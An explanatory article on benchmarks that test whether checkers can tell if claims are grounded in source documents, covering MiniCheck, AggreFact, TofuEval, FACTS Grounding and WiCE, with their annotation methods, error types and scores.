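# Benchmarks for checking whether claims are grounded in source documents

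## What does it mean for a claim to be grounded in a document?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text, but some of it has no basis in the material they were given. Researchers call such passages hallucinations. Programs called checkers try to catch them in, for example, meeting summaries and answers that cite web pages. A grounding benchmark measures how well checkers do this. It is a collection of documents paired with claims, in which human annotators have marked each claim as supported or unsupported by its document. The checker reads each pair and returns a verdict, and its score depends on how well its verdicts match the human ones.

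Each item is a triple (D, c, y). D is the grounding document, the only evidence that counts. The claim c may be a single small fact, a sentence or a whole summary, depending on the benchmark. The label y is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. A checker is a function M(D, c) that returns 0 or 1. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the pooled benchmark LLM-AggreFact, uses this setup and counts a claim that comes with several documents as supported if at least one of them supports all of it. A claim whose evidence is split across documents fails under that rule, unless someone first joins the documents into one. *MiniCheck* did not find joining documents necessary in any of the datasets it studied.

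Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "supports" means. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, told their annotators to accept a sentence if the document states or implies it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a more concrete test, which is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the claim after "According to the document" is put in front of it. Their example is an encyclopedia paragraph about George Harrison. It gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968), but not his age at the time. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, because a reader can work out his age from the two dates. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be judged as written, because a reader can't tell who "he" is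 or which year is meant. Someone has to rewrite it so that it stands alone, a step known as decontextualisation.

Some claims follow from a document only if the reader adds background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give a harder case, in which a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which not everyone does. Rashkin and colleagues' definition allows for this by asking for agreement "with a chosen level of confidence", but this leaves the border between implication and outside knowledge somewhat unclear.

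### Grounding and truth

A grounded claim need not be true, and a true claim need not be grounded.

A statement can be true but missing from the document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary and the BBC journalist's summary both placed the election in 2016. The year was correct, but the article did not contain it, so on a strict reading the date is unsupported.

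The strict reading is disputed for summaries. Maynez and colleagues themselves argued for tolerating true additions, since a good sports report, for example, draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also acknowledges that such additions could improve summaries. However, annotators in the Maynez study found that over 90% of the information the models added was wrong, so a checker that flagged every addition would rarely have flagged a true one. Those models are now very old, though, and the ones with broad prior training already had the largest share of true additions, so the strict rule presumably flags more true statements today.

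A false claim can also be grounded, if the document contains it. If a biography gives the wrong year for an album, a summary that repeats the wrong year is supported, while one that silently corrects it is not. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) swapped the names of people and places in background sentences on 20 topics, so that every sentence became false, and then measured how far six language models grounded their text in them. The models relied on the false sentences less than on true ones, but still relied on them, and the grounding score counted this as grounding.

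One reason to measure grounding without judging truth is that it separates checking a claim against a source from checking the source itself. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. A checker then needs no more knowledge of the world than an ordinary reader has, and whoever picks the documents is responsible for their accuracy. Another reason is diagnostic, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates with questions about geography. A model can ignore the text it received and still answer correctly from memory, which marking answers right or wrong would miss. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* also separates grounding from recall, excluding the question of whether models answer correctly from memory when they have no document.

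### One sentence, four facts

*MiniCheck* illustrates the task with a sentence from TofuEval, a benchmark of summaries of interviews and council meetings. In the source interview, Lin says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, like weather and now labor problems. Trippler replies that those things are in the airlines' control, then adds, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together."

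A language model summarised the exchange as "Some airlines argue that factors like weather and labor problems are beyond their control", followed by "but experts disagree". This reads like a fair summary. To check it, *MiniCheck* splits it into atomic facts, the smallest statements that one can check separately:

| Atomic fact | Evidence in the interview | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | Lin's remark | Supported |
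| Some airlines argue that labor problems are beyond their control | Lin's remark | Supported |
| Experts disagree about weather | Trippler concedes the point: "Weather, I understand" | Unsupported |
| Experts disagree about labor problems | Trippler tells the airlines to get it together | Supported |

The document doesn't support the part of the sentence about a disagreement over weather. A claim is supported only if all of its parts are, so the whole sentence gets the label 0. TofuEval's annotators gave the same reason in their written explanation and classified the error as a contradiction. The label would be 0 even if an expert outside the document blamed airlines for bad-weather delays.

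The error is easy to miss because three quarters of the sentence is fine, and a checker that relies on general resemblance will tend to accept it. Trippler's opening reply, taken alone, also supports the faulty part, since "those" covers weather as well as labor. Only the next few words exclude weather, so a checker has to read the two remarks together.

This does not mean a checker must split every sentence into atomic facts first. *MiniCheck* tested splitting with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the model's average score went from 75.3% to 75.6%. Claims in the paper's data typically contain two to four atomic facts, so splitting them multiplied the cost by about two to four. The table is best read as a description of what a checker has to get right, whatever method it uses.

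### Kinds of error and textual entailment

An unsupported claim can conflict with the source or add to it. Maynez and colleagues make a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error combines material from the document wrongly. For example, one summary of the Goldsmith article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", but the article describes Khan as Labour's candidate and Boris Johnson as the mayor. An extrinsic error adds something that isn't in the document, such as the first name "Nigel" that another model gave to Goldsmith. Intrinsic errors are a slightly wider class than contradictions, because the document may neither confirm nor contradict a wrong combination. In the BBC study, more than 70% of the summaries had an intrinsic or extrinsic error, and most of the errors were extrinsic.

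This division resembles an older language-processing task called textual entailment, or natural language inference. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). With the document as premise and the claim as hypothesis, entailment becomes "supported", while contradiction and neutral both become "unsupported". *MiniCheck* merges the labels this way, partly because contradictions are rare in its data. *TRUE* (2022), a study that compared checkers, also recommends two labels, and that anyone who collects finer ones specify how to convert them. Merging the labels makes datasets comparable but loses information. For example, the airline sentence, which misreports what a speaker said, and the year 2016, a correct detail from elsewhere, both get the label 0.

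### Kinds of checker

Entailment models were an early choice for checking claims because they were already built for nearly the same task. Most of them take only short inputs, so a checker such as SummaC-ZS splits the document into sentences or paragraphs, scores the claim against each piece and keeps the highest score. This works well when one passage is enough to judge the claim, but it can fail when the evidence is spread across different pieces.

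Question-answering methods check claims indirectly. QAFactEval, for example, picks out phrases in the claim, generates questions that those phrases answer, answers those questions from the document, and measures how much the two sets of answers overlap. *TRUE* found that entailment and question-answering methods did better than the other approaches of the time, and that combining the two did better still.

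Prompted language models need no special training. The user gives the model the document and the claim and asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether the document states or implies the claim. This can be expensive, because a single long answer can contain dozens of facts to check. Running GPT-4 over the roughly 13,000 test items of LLM-AggreFact cost $107 in 2024.

That expense is the reason to use small models trained for the task. The best model in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and did the same job for 24 cents, with accuracy close to GPT-4's. Its training data included 14,000 artificial examples. In many of them, a fact follows only from two sentences combined. Deleting one of those sentences produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the fact, and training on both versions pushes the model to check every part of a claim.

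Many of these checkers produce a score on a scale rather than a yes or no. The user then has to choose a threshold, often the midpoint of the scale, above which the claim counts as supported.

### Where the claims come from

*MiniCheck* distinguishes three settings in which a model's claims meet a document. They matter because the same label can mean different things in each.

With a fixed document, the text to check is a summary or something similar, and the source it should agree with is known from the start. Checking is also cheaper because every sentence is compared with the same document. GPT-4 could judge all the sentences of a TofuEval summary at once, which reduced the cost for that test set from $16.70 to $6.72 with similar accuracy.

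In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents that seem relevant to a question, and a model then writes an answer from them. The model may combine the sources incorrectly or fill gaps with information from its training.

In post-hoc grounding the order is reversed. The model writes from memory, and a search afterwards looks for evidence. An "unsupported" label may then mean that the model was wrong, or only that the search came back with the wrong page. The volume of checking also grows quickly. *MiniCheck* cites a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each with 26 to 41 atomic facts; with five documents per fact, that makes 130 to 205 checks for one short text. (One dataset in the pool, WiCE, fits none of the three, since people wrote its claims for Wikipedia.)

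### Scoring checkers and scoring writers

The usual score for a checker is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepts 90% of the supported claims and rejects 60% of the unsupported ones scores 75%. A checker that gives every claim the same label scores 50%, however common that label is in the benchmark.

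Some benchmarks with "grounding" in the name measure how well a model writes grounded text, rather than how well it checks whether claims are grounded. A prominent example is Google's FACTS Grounding, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It has 1,719 prompts, each containing a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), a request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. Because every new model writes new answers, people can't label them in advance, so other language models act as judges. They disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, because a vague answer is easy to ground but unhelpful. For example, someone who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy learns little from being told that it is clean but has some challenges. Each remaining answer passes only if the judge finds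 no ungrounded claim in it.

The leaderboard opened in December 2024 with a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in first place at 83.6%, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). A year later, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but replaced the three original judges with two newer ones. The best of the 15 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. The lower top score does not show a decline, since both the models and the judges had changed.

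The judges are checkers too, and they make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges' ratings of 320 answers with human ratings. Their published figures imply that people rated 68 of the answers as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of these and GPT-5 caught 46. Both also rejected some answers that people had accepted, and their balanced accuracy works out to about 66% and 70%, respectively.

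## How do AggreFact and TofuEval test the checking of summaries?

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced AggreFact, which tests checkers on labelled news summaries pooled from nine existing datasets. TofuEval (2024), which also has Liyan Tang as first author, tests checkers on newly labelled summaries of interviews and council meetings.

### Two kinds of news summary

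The summaries in AggreFact are of news articles from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with three bullet points that an editor wrote as highlights. XSum takes BBC articles and uses the first sentence of each as the summary and the rest as the text to summarise. Summarisers trained on one collection or the other picked up its style. Those trained on CNN/DailyMail write about three sentences and keep close to the article's wording, sometimes copying whole sentences, while those trained on XSum write a single sentence that puts the story in new words.

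When an article's first sentence is used as the "correct" summary, the rest of the article may not support it. For example, a journalist may give a person's first name there and never repeat it. Maynez and colleagues, whose BBC study became the XSumFaith dataset, had annotators check the journalists' sentences as well as the models' and found unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences. A summariser trained on such examples learns to add details that aren't in the article.

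XSum summaries therefore contain far more errors than CNN/DailyMail ones. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected labels for 2,250 summaries from the two collections. Annotators found at least one error in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones.

The two collections also differ in the kinds of errors they contain. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) examined an earlier set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, only 14% of which had errors. Most of these errors were intrinsic and came from shortening a sentence or joining two together. For example, one summary put two boys from Delaware in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. In XSum summaries by BART, one of the best summarisers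 of the time, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. A checker that is good at noticing names and numbers missing from the source therefore has an advantage on XSum, while on CNN/DailyMail it more often has to notice that details from the source have been combined incorrectly. AggreFact reports results for the two collections separately for this reason.

### From nine sets of labels to one

AggreFact grew out of SummaC, a benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and colleagues assembled from six datasets (*SUMMAC*, 2021). They converted every label to supported or unsupported. They scored checkers by balanced accuracy because the share of supported summaries ranged from 6.6% in one dataset to 90.6% in another.

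SummaC also introduced two checkers, SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv. SummaC-ZS, the best-match checker described earlier, scores each sentence of a summary separately and averages the results. In the paper's example, the three sentences of a summary score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, which is fairly high even though the last sentence has no support. SummaC-Conv uses the whole spread of scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest. It got the best result on the benchmark, 74.4%.

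Tang and colleagues kept five of the six datasets and added four. They dropped CoGenSumm, which was designed for ranking pairs of summaries. The two summaries in a pair may both be good or both be bad.

The nine datasets were labelled by very different annotators, partly because their creators had different experiences with crowd workers. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried crowdsourcing for their dataset, FactCC. The workers agreed with each other too rarely for the labels to be usable, so the researchers labelled 931 development items and 503 test items themselves. *SummEval* (2020) collected ratings from crowd workers and experts, and found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings.

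Pagnoni and colleagues had more success. They gave their workers a tutorial and a qualification test, planted artificial errors to check whether they were paying attention, and asked for the type of each error. On a small sample, the majority verdict of three workers agreed closely with an expert's, with a kappa of 0.86. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) Individual workers agreed with one another much less, with a kappa of 0.58.

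Annotators also judged different units of text. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had annotators judge each sentence, while Maynez's annotators marked the exact words that lacked support. For *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), which AggreFact calls Cao'22, two of the paper's authors and three graduate students labelled individual entities, such as names and dates. The table gives the details, using AggreFact's short names for the datasets.

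| Dataset | Summaries from | Annotators | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | CNN/DailyMail | 2 authors | Sentence | Not reported |
| Wang'20 | Both | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.51 (CNN/DailyMail), 0.34 (XSum) |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 5 crowd workers, 3 authors | Summary | 0.70 |
| Polytope | CNN/DailyMail | Trained annotators, one per summary | Span of words | None possible |
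| Cao'22 | XSum | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Entity | 0.81 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 3 trained annotators | Span of words | 0.80 |
| FRANK | Both | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.53 |
| Goyal'21 | Both | 2 authors | Span of words | Not reported |
| CLIFF | Both | 2 experts | Word | 0.45 (CNN/DailyMail), 0.35 (XSum) |

The agreement figures, which run from 0.34 to 0.81, don't rank the datasets by quality because the annotators did different tasks, such as judging whether a sentence has an error or which entities are wrong. The measures also differ, since Wang's figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. AggreFact differs slightly from the original papers. It gives 0.53 for FRANK where Pagnoni's paper has 0.58, and it lists FactCC as labelled by whole summary, although Kryściński and his co-authors split the summaries and labelled single sentences.

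Each dataset needs its own rule for converting annotations into a yes-or-no label. SummEval's annotators rated consistency from 1 to 5, and Laban and colleagues counted a summary as supported only if every annotator gave it a 5. For FRANK, they used the majority judgment. For XSumFaith, they merged intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so a summary that adds information missing from the source counts as unsupported even if the information is true.

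These rules can greatly change a dataset. Polytope's annotators recorded many kinds of fault, including important omissions. SummaC treated omissions as inconsistencies, which helps explain why only 6.6% of Polytope's summaries were labeled consistent. Tang and colleagues changed the rule because a summary can leave something out and still be fully supported.

However, no conversion rule can fix a disagreement about what counts as the document. Wang and colleagues noticed that the missing first sentence made XSum summaries hard to judge, so they put it back at the top of the article before annotation. Maynez's annotators judged summaries against the article without it. A summary that includes a first name found only in that sentence would be supported under Wang's procedure but unsupported under Maynez's.

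### A hundred conflicting labels

Some summaries were in more than one dataset, mostly because FRANK and XSumFaith both included output from the same XSum summarisers. Tang and her co-authors removed the duplicates. In doing so, they found 100 summaries whose labels differed between datasets, 98 between FRANK and XSumFaith and two between FRANK and SummEval. They read these summaries and decided the labels themselves.

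A hundred is small compared with the roughly 9,300 summaries in the finished benchmark. But conflicts can be found only where two datasets overlap, so the other labels may contain similar undetected mistakes.

Annotators disagreed even more about the type of error. Tang and colleagues translated the error categories of four datasets into a shared scheme, and the same summaries had a very different mix of errors in FRANK than in XSumFaith. Some of this difference comes from the translation. For instance, FRANK's "out of article" category covers both invented names and invented events, which the shared scheme separates. In other cases, the original annotators drew the line between intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently. AggreFact's yes-or-no labels are therefore probably more dependable than its error types.

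### Old and new summarisers

By 2022 several new checkers had reported better scores than their predecessors, but many of the labelled summaries came from obsolete summarisers that made obvious mistakes. Tang and colleagues suspected that checkers were mostly getting better at catching errors that summarisers no longer made, and they created AggreFact mainly to test this.

To find out, they sorted the summaries into three groups by the model that wrote them:

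- OLD contains mostly models from before the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. One example is the pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the article.
- EXFORMER contains early Transformer models, such as BERTSum and GPT-2.
- FTSOTA, short for "fine-tuned state of the art", contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, the leading trained summarisers in 2022.

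In the CNN/DailyMail test set, 2,166 of the 3,100 summaries are in OLD and only 559 are in FTSOTA, so a single score for the whole collection would mainly measure performance on summaries from old models. The XSum test set is more even, with 430 summaries in OLD, 423 in EXFORMER and 558 in FTSOTA.

The table shows balanced accuracy (in %) for three of the nine checkers the researchers tested. SummaC-Conv is the entailment model described above, QAFactEval compares answers to questions, and the third is ChatGPT, given a simple yes-or-no prompt. The first two needed a threshold, which they set separately for each dataset and age group.

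| Checker | CNN/DailyMail: OLD | EXFORMER | FTSOTA | XSum: OLD | EXFORMER | FTSOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT (yes or no) | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine checkers did worse on the newest summarisers than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues put the average drop at about 10 points. That figure fits the five trained checkers, but the four ways of prompting ChatGPT lost about 16 points on average. QAFactEval fell from the best checker on old summaries to the fifth best on new ones, so its overall score would have been a poor reason to choose it in 2022 for checking BART's output.

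The drop seems to be real rather than an accident of pooling datasets, though its size depends heavily on the checker and the dataset. The old and new summaries come partly from different datasets, so the pooled scores may reflect different annotators as well as different errors. But FRANK used one procedure for summarisers of all three ages, and within it QAFactEval still fell from 77.3% to 54.7% and SummaC-Conv from 72.8% to 60.1%. DAE, which judges each grammatical link between words separately, hardly changed. In SummEval, which also covers all three ages, QAFactEval fell again but SummaC-Conv improved slightly.

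Some of the groups are also very small. Polytope supplies 34 FTSOTA summaries to the test set, and scores on them ranged from 17.6% to 97.1%. These scores are all whole multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the 34 summaries share one label. If so, a checker could get a perfect score by always giving that label. But this doesn't explain the drop, because leaving Polytope out would raise QAFactEval's FTSOTA score only from 61.6% to about 63.5%.

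XSum shows no similar decline. The trained checkers mostly did best on its newest summaries, and the ChatGPT checkers on the middle group. But scores were low for all groups and rarely passed 70%, possibly because XSum summaries reword the article so heavily that checkers have difficulty matching even a correct summary to its source. Trained checkers were also worse at finding the same types of error in XSum than in CNN/DailyMail. Among summaries whose only error was an invented noun phrase, QAFactEval caught 79.1% on CNN/DailyMail and 55.1% on XSum.

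These scores date from 2022 and 2023, and the summarisers described as "new" are now outdated. Even then, Tang and colleagues pointed out that people preferred summaries by GPT-3, a general language model, to those of the FTSOTA group, and that existing checkers could not reliably find the errors in GPT-3's summaries. They asked for labelled summaries from large language models and for labels on material other than news, and TofuEval provides both.

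### How TofuEval was made

TofuEval starts with 100 transcripts, half of interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and half of city council meetings. The transcripts are 800 to 1,200 words long, short enough for every model in the study to read but long enough that the models could make mistakes. AggreFact's articles are shorter, averaging about 500 words.

Tang and colleagues then had a language model propose three topics for each transcript, each about five words long. One topic for the airline interview was passengers' rights and legislation. Five models wrote a short summary of each transcript on each topic: GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was behind ChatGPT at the time, and four smaller open models (Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM). This produced 1,500 texts. After the team discarded the few that weren't summaries, 1,479 summaries with 3,966 sentences remained.

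The annotators, who were professional linguists, read the transcript and judged whether it supported each sentence, with the rest of the summary in view. When they judged a sentence unsupported, they briefly explained why. They also rated how well the summary kept to its topic. Each task took 36 minutes on average. A summary counts as supported only if all of its sentences are.

The linguists' first verdicts did not agree especially well. On a subset that two people labelled, kappa was 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for meetings. The written explanations showed that some annotators had marked a sentence as unsupported because the summary was incomplete or the sentence strayed from the topic, neither of which is a grounding error. The researchers reviewed the explanations without knowing which model had written each summary, and removed such labels. They could not find errors that annotators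 had overlooked, because those had no explanations to review.

The same explanations were the basis for a list of error types. TofuEval has seven:

- information from outside the document
- attaching a property or event to the wrong person or thing
- stating an opinion as a fact
- faulty reasoning
- the wrong tense or modality, such as "has" for "could"
- contradiction
- a subtle shift in meaning

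One summary of the airline interview states an opinion as fact. Trippler, the travel expert, says he thinks the airlines have forfeited their right to operate without some government intervention, but the summary reports that they "have forfeited the right to self-regulate". A summary about carmakers contains faulty reasoning. It reports that General Motors, Ford and Daimler Chrysler plan to cut a total of 300,000 jobs, but the cuts in the transcript are 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which add up to 100,000.

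Both examples use material from the transcript, so a checker can't catch them by looking for words that don't appear in it. Opinions are especially likely to cause errors in summaries of conversations, where several people make claims and the summary has to keep track of who said what.

### Main and marginal topics

The annotators classed about three quarters of the proposed topics as main topics, meaning that they were central to the conversation. The rest were marginal topics, which came up only briefly or, in a few cases, hardly at all. Tang and colleagues kept these because a reader might still ask about them.

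Models made more errors on marginal topics. In the interviews, 17.5% of sentences about main topics were unsupported, compared with 27.8% of sentences about marginal ones. In the meetings, the figures were 14.4% and 27.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did much better than the four open models, but even its error rate in the meetings rose from 4.4% on main topics to 9.4% on marginal ones.

The extra errors were mostly information from outside the transcript. When a transcript contained little about a topic, the open models filled the summary with background knowledge or guesses. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this far less. It tended to write about something else from the transcript, or occasionally replied that the document did not discuss the topic. These responses are poor answers to the request, but they are still grounded.

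The checkers had the opposite difficulty, as their balanced accuracy on single sentences shows (in %):

| Checker | Interviews: main | Interviews: marginal | Meetings: main | Meetings: marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |
| AlignScore | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |

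Every checker in the table did worse on main topics, with GPT-4 dropping 15 points on the interviews and 23 on the meetings. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because outside information is the easiest error to detect. Summaries of marginal topics contain a lot of it, often a name or an event that the transcript never mentions. On main topics, the models writing the summaries had plenty of material, and their mistakes were more often distortions of it. The breakdown by error type fits this hypothesis. The checkers caught a good share of the outside information, although GPT-3.5-Turbo caught only about half, and most checkers did worse on other errors.

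At first, the specialised checkers seemed to do very well. AlignScore, a small model trained for this kind of comparison, beat GPT-4 on the main topics of the interviews. Four open language models scored between 48% and 62% across the four columns, which is close to guessing.

AlignScore and GPT-4 made very different errors, however, even though their balanced accuracy differed by only about four points. On the main topics of the interviews, GPT-4 missed 69% of the unsupported sentences but raised a false alarm on only 1.4% of the supported ones. AlignScore missed 38% and raised a false alarm on 24%. Suppose each checks 1,000 such sentences, of which 175 are unsupported, the same proportion as in the whole benchmark. GPT-4 would catch about 55 errors, with 12 false alarms, while AlignScore would catch about 109, with nearly 200 false alarms. AlignScore is the better choice if someone has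 time to look at every flagged sentence, but GPT-4 would waste much less of that person's time.

This trade-off also qualifies the paper's conclusion that specialised checkers were better than language models at catching every type of error. The checkers caught more errors partly because they flagged more sentences of all kinds.

A checker that correctly rejects a sentence may do so for the wrong reason. To test for this, Tang and colleagues took 20 correct rejections from each of six language models and compared the models' explanations with those the linguists had written. GPT-4's explanations were right 80% of the time, and those of the other five models were right between 40% and 60% of the time. These samples are small, but they suggest that the weaker models' scores overstated how often they had found the error.

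All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores are best read as a record of checkers from 2022 to 2024. The pattern of errors may well still hold, since people also find outside information easier to spot than a distorted detail.

### Whole summaries and single sentences

AggreFact mostly labels whole summaries, while TofuEval labels each sentence. The unit affects the error rate even when the underlying judgments are the same. In TofuEval's summaries of the main topics of interviews, 17.5% of sentences are unsupported, but 37.2% of summaries are, because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary count as unsupported. It therefore makes little sense to compare error rates across benchmarks unless they use the same unit. This is one reason FactCC, which labels single sentences, has a much lower error rate than FRANK, which labels three-sentence summaries.

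Checkers' scores also depend on whether they judge whole summaries or single sentences. GPT-4 scored 56.6% on summaries of the meetings' main topics when it judged each summary as a whole. When it judged each sentence separately, and the researchers rejected any summary with a rejected sentence, it scored 74.7% on the same summaries. A checker has more chances to overlook something in a long text, and people who give one label to a whole summary can miss a small local error in the same way.

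Checking a summary one sentence at a time can miss errors that exist only between sentences, such as a "they" with no referent or two events in the wrong order. FRANK's annotators saw each sentence in context and had categories for both kinds of error. TofuEval's annotators also saw the whole summary, but Tang and colleagues did not ask them to label errors that spanned several sentences, because the task was already demanding enough.

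Both benchmarks use errors that models made when summarising. Artificial errors can be a poor substitute, because Goyal and Durrett found that a common way of making them, by swapping names, numbers and pronouns, produced a different mix of errors from real summarisers. The errors in the two benchmarks have different origins. AggreFact's summarisers were trained on news examples, including faulty ones from XSum, and reproduced the faults. TofuEval's models were prompted without such training, and some of their errors come from requests that couldn't be met from the transcript. A checker that works well on errors from one source may not work well on errors from the other. QAFactEval, for example, scored 80.3% on AggreFact's old CNN/DailyMail summaries and 53.9% on sentences about the main topics of TofuEval's interviews.

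AggreFact combines judgements from crowd workers, students, trained annotators and researchers, who followed nine sets of instructions, whereas TofuEval's linguists all followed one set and received individual feedback as they worked. The linguists' initial agreement was still no higher than in some of AggreFact's crowdsourced parts, so their professional background alone did not guarantee higher agreement. TofuEval's clearer advantage is that it gives a reason for each "unsupported" label. Readers can check that reason against the transcript, but they can check most of AggreFact's labels only by judging the summary again.

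## How does WiCE test real Wikipedia claims against the pages they cite?

*WiCE*, short for Wikipedia Citation Entailment (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), tests checkers on sentences written by people, whereas AggreFact and TofuEval use sentences written by models. Each claim is a sentence from a Wikipedia article, and its grounding document is the web page or pages it cites. Annotators compared each claim with those pages.

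### Why real sentences?

Most entailment datasets of the time had very short documents, often a single sentence, while the cited pages in WiCE average about 120 sentences. DocNLI was one of the few datasets with long documents, but many of its errors were artificial, made for example by replacing words. Such errors tend to leave clues. If certain words appear mostly in false claims, a model can learn to pick the right label from those words without reading the document.

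The errors in WiCE arose in ordinary editing, when an editor slightly misread a source or added a detail that the source doesn't contain. Kamoi and colleagues measured how many of a claim's word pairs appear in its cited page, and found similar proportions for supported and unsupported claims. A checker therefore can't reliably distinguish the two by counting shared words.

The WiCE paper says that many of the unsupported claims are probably true and just missing from the cited page, so the project's slides are a little harsh in calling them "mistakes by Wikipedia authors". The distinction matters because nearly all language models were trained on Wikipedia. Remembering a sentence from Wikipedia doesn't help a model determine whether a particular web page supports it, and could even make the model more likely to accept a claim that the page doesn't support.

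WiCE uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for professional fact-checking, where real examples are hard to collect in large numbers. Wikipedia is an imperfect stand-in because political claims and social media posts are written very differently from encyclopedia sentences.

### Choosing the claims

The claims come from SIDE, an earlier dataset for finding better citations for Wikipedia. SIDE keeps only one cited page per claim, even where the article cites several, so Kamoi and colleagues fetched the cited pages again from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used the August 2019 versions of both Wikipedia and the archive. Their extraction software left in stray text such as "Click for more", which they kept because real use involves similar noise.

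Most of the sentences did not survive the filters. Kamoi and colleagues give the counts for the development set, the part of the data meant for tuning models:

| Claims that remain after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Sentences from SIDE | 4,545 |
| Ordinary sentences with one or two citations, placed at the end | 2,577 |
| Cited pages found in the archive and converted to text | 1,661 |
| Sentences that split into two to six parts | 1,343 |
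| Sentences that a weak entailment model did not fully accept | 739 |

The 739 claims are 16.3% of the original number. Annotators did not label all of them, and the published development set has 349 claims.

The last filter removed easy cases. Kamoi and colleagues ran an entailment model called RoBERTa-Large over the parts of each claim and dropped the claim if the model classified every part as supported. They chose a fairly weak model to avoid biasing the dataset against the strongest ones.

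This filter makes WiCE a poor guide to how well Wikipedia is sourced. Only a third of the claims in the development set are fully supported, but the filter had removed 604 claims, most of which were presumably well supported. If all 604 were fully supported, along with a third of the rest, the share among the 1,343 claims before filtering would be about 63%. The filter must also have removed some unsupported claims that the weak model wrongly classified as supported, and those would have made good test cases.

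### Splitting a claim into subclaims

Wikipedia sentences often contain several facts, so Kamoi and colleagues split them before annotation using a method called Claim-Split. It prompts GPT-3.5 with six worked examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts". The resulting subclaims are close to atomic facts but sometimes contain more than one detail.

Crowd workers checked how GPT-3.5 had split 700 claims into subclaims. They judged 97.7% of the subclaims faithful to the original sentence, and found that the subclaims covered everything in the original sentence for 92.3% of the claims. Altogether, 8.6% of the claims had an error of either kind. Kamoi and colleagues corrected these errors by hand in the development and test sets.

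Some errors are omissions, such as a missing parenthesis, but others come from splitting the sentence. One sentence reported that Elisabeth Murdoch set up a company after quitting as a broadcaster, and its subclaims contained both events but not their order. The instructions to the crowd workers include a worse example, about a politician who was the only member of a health exchange to vote against a pay rise. A careless split produces the false subclaim that she was the exchange's only member.

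A sentence about an altar shows how a claim gets its label, and how a bad split can change it. The sentence describes a 17th-century fresco whose figures interact with a framed 13th-century icon of the Madonna, followed by "(1638), painted by Mario Balassi". Kamoi and colleagues print GPT-3.5's three subclaims without labels. Suppose that the cited page describes a fresco that Balassi painted in 1638 around a much older icon:

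| Subclaim | Label |
|---|---|
| The main altar houses a 17th-century fresco | Supported |
| The fresco shows figures interacting with the 13th-century icon | Supported |
| Mario Balassi painted the icon in 1638 | Not supported |

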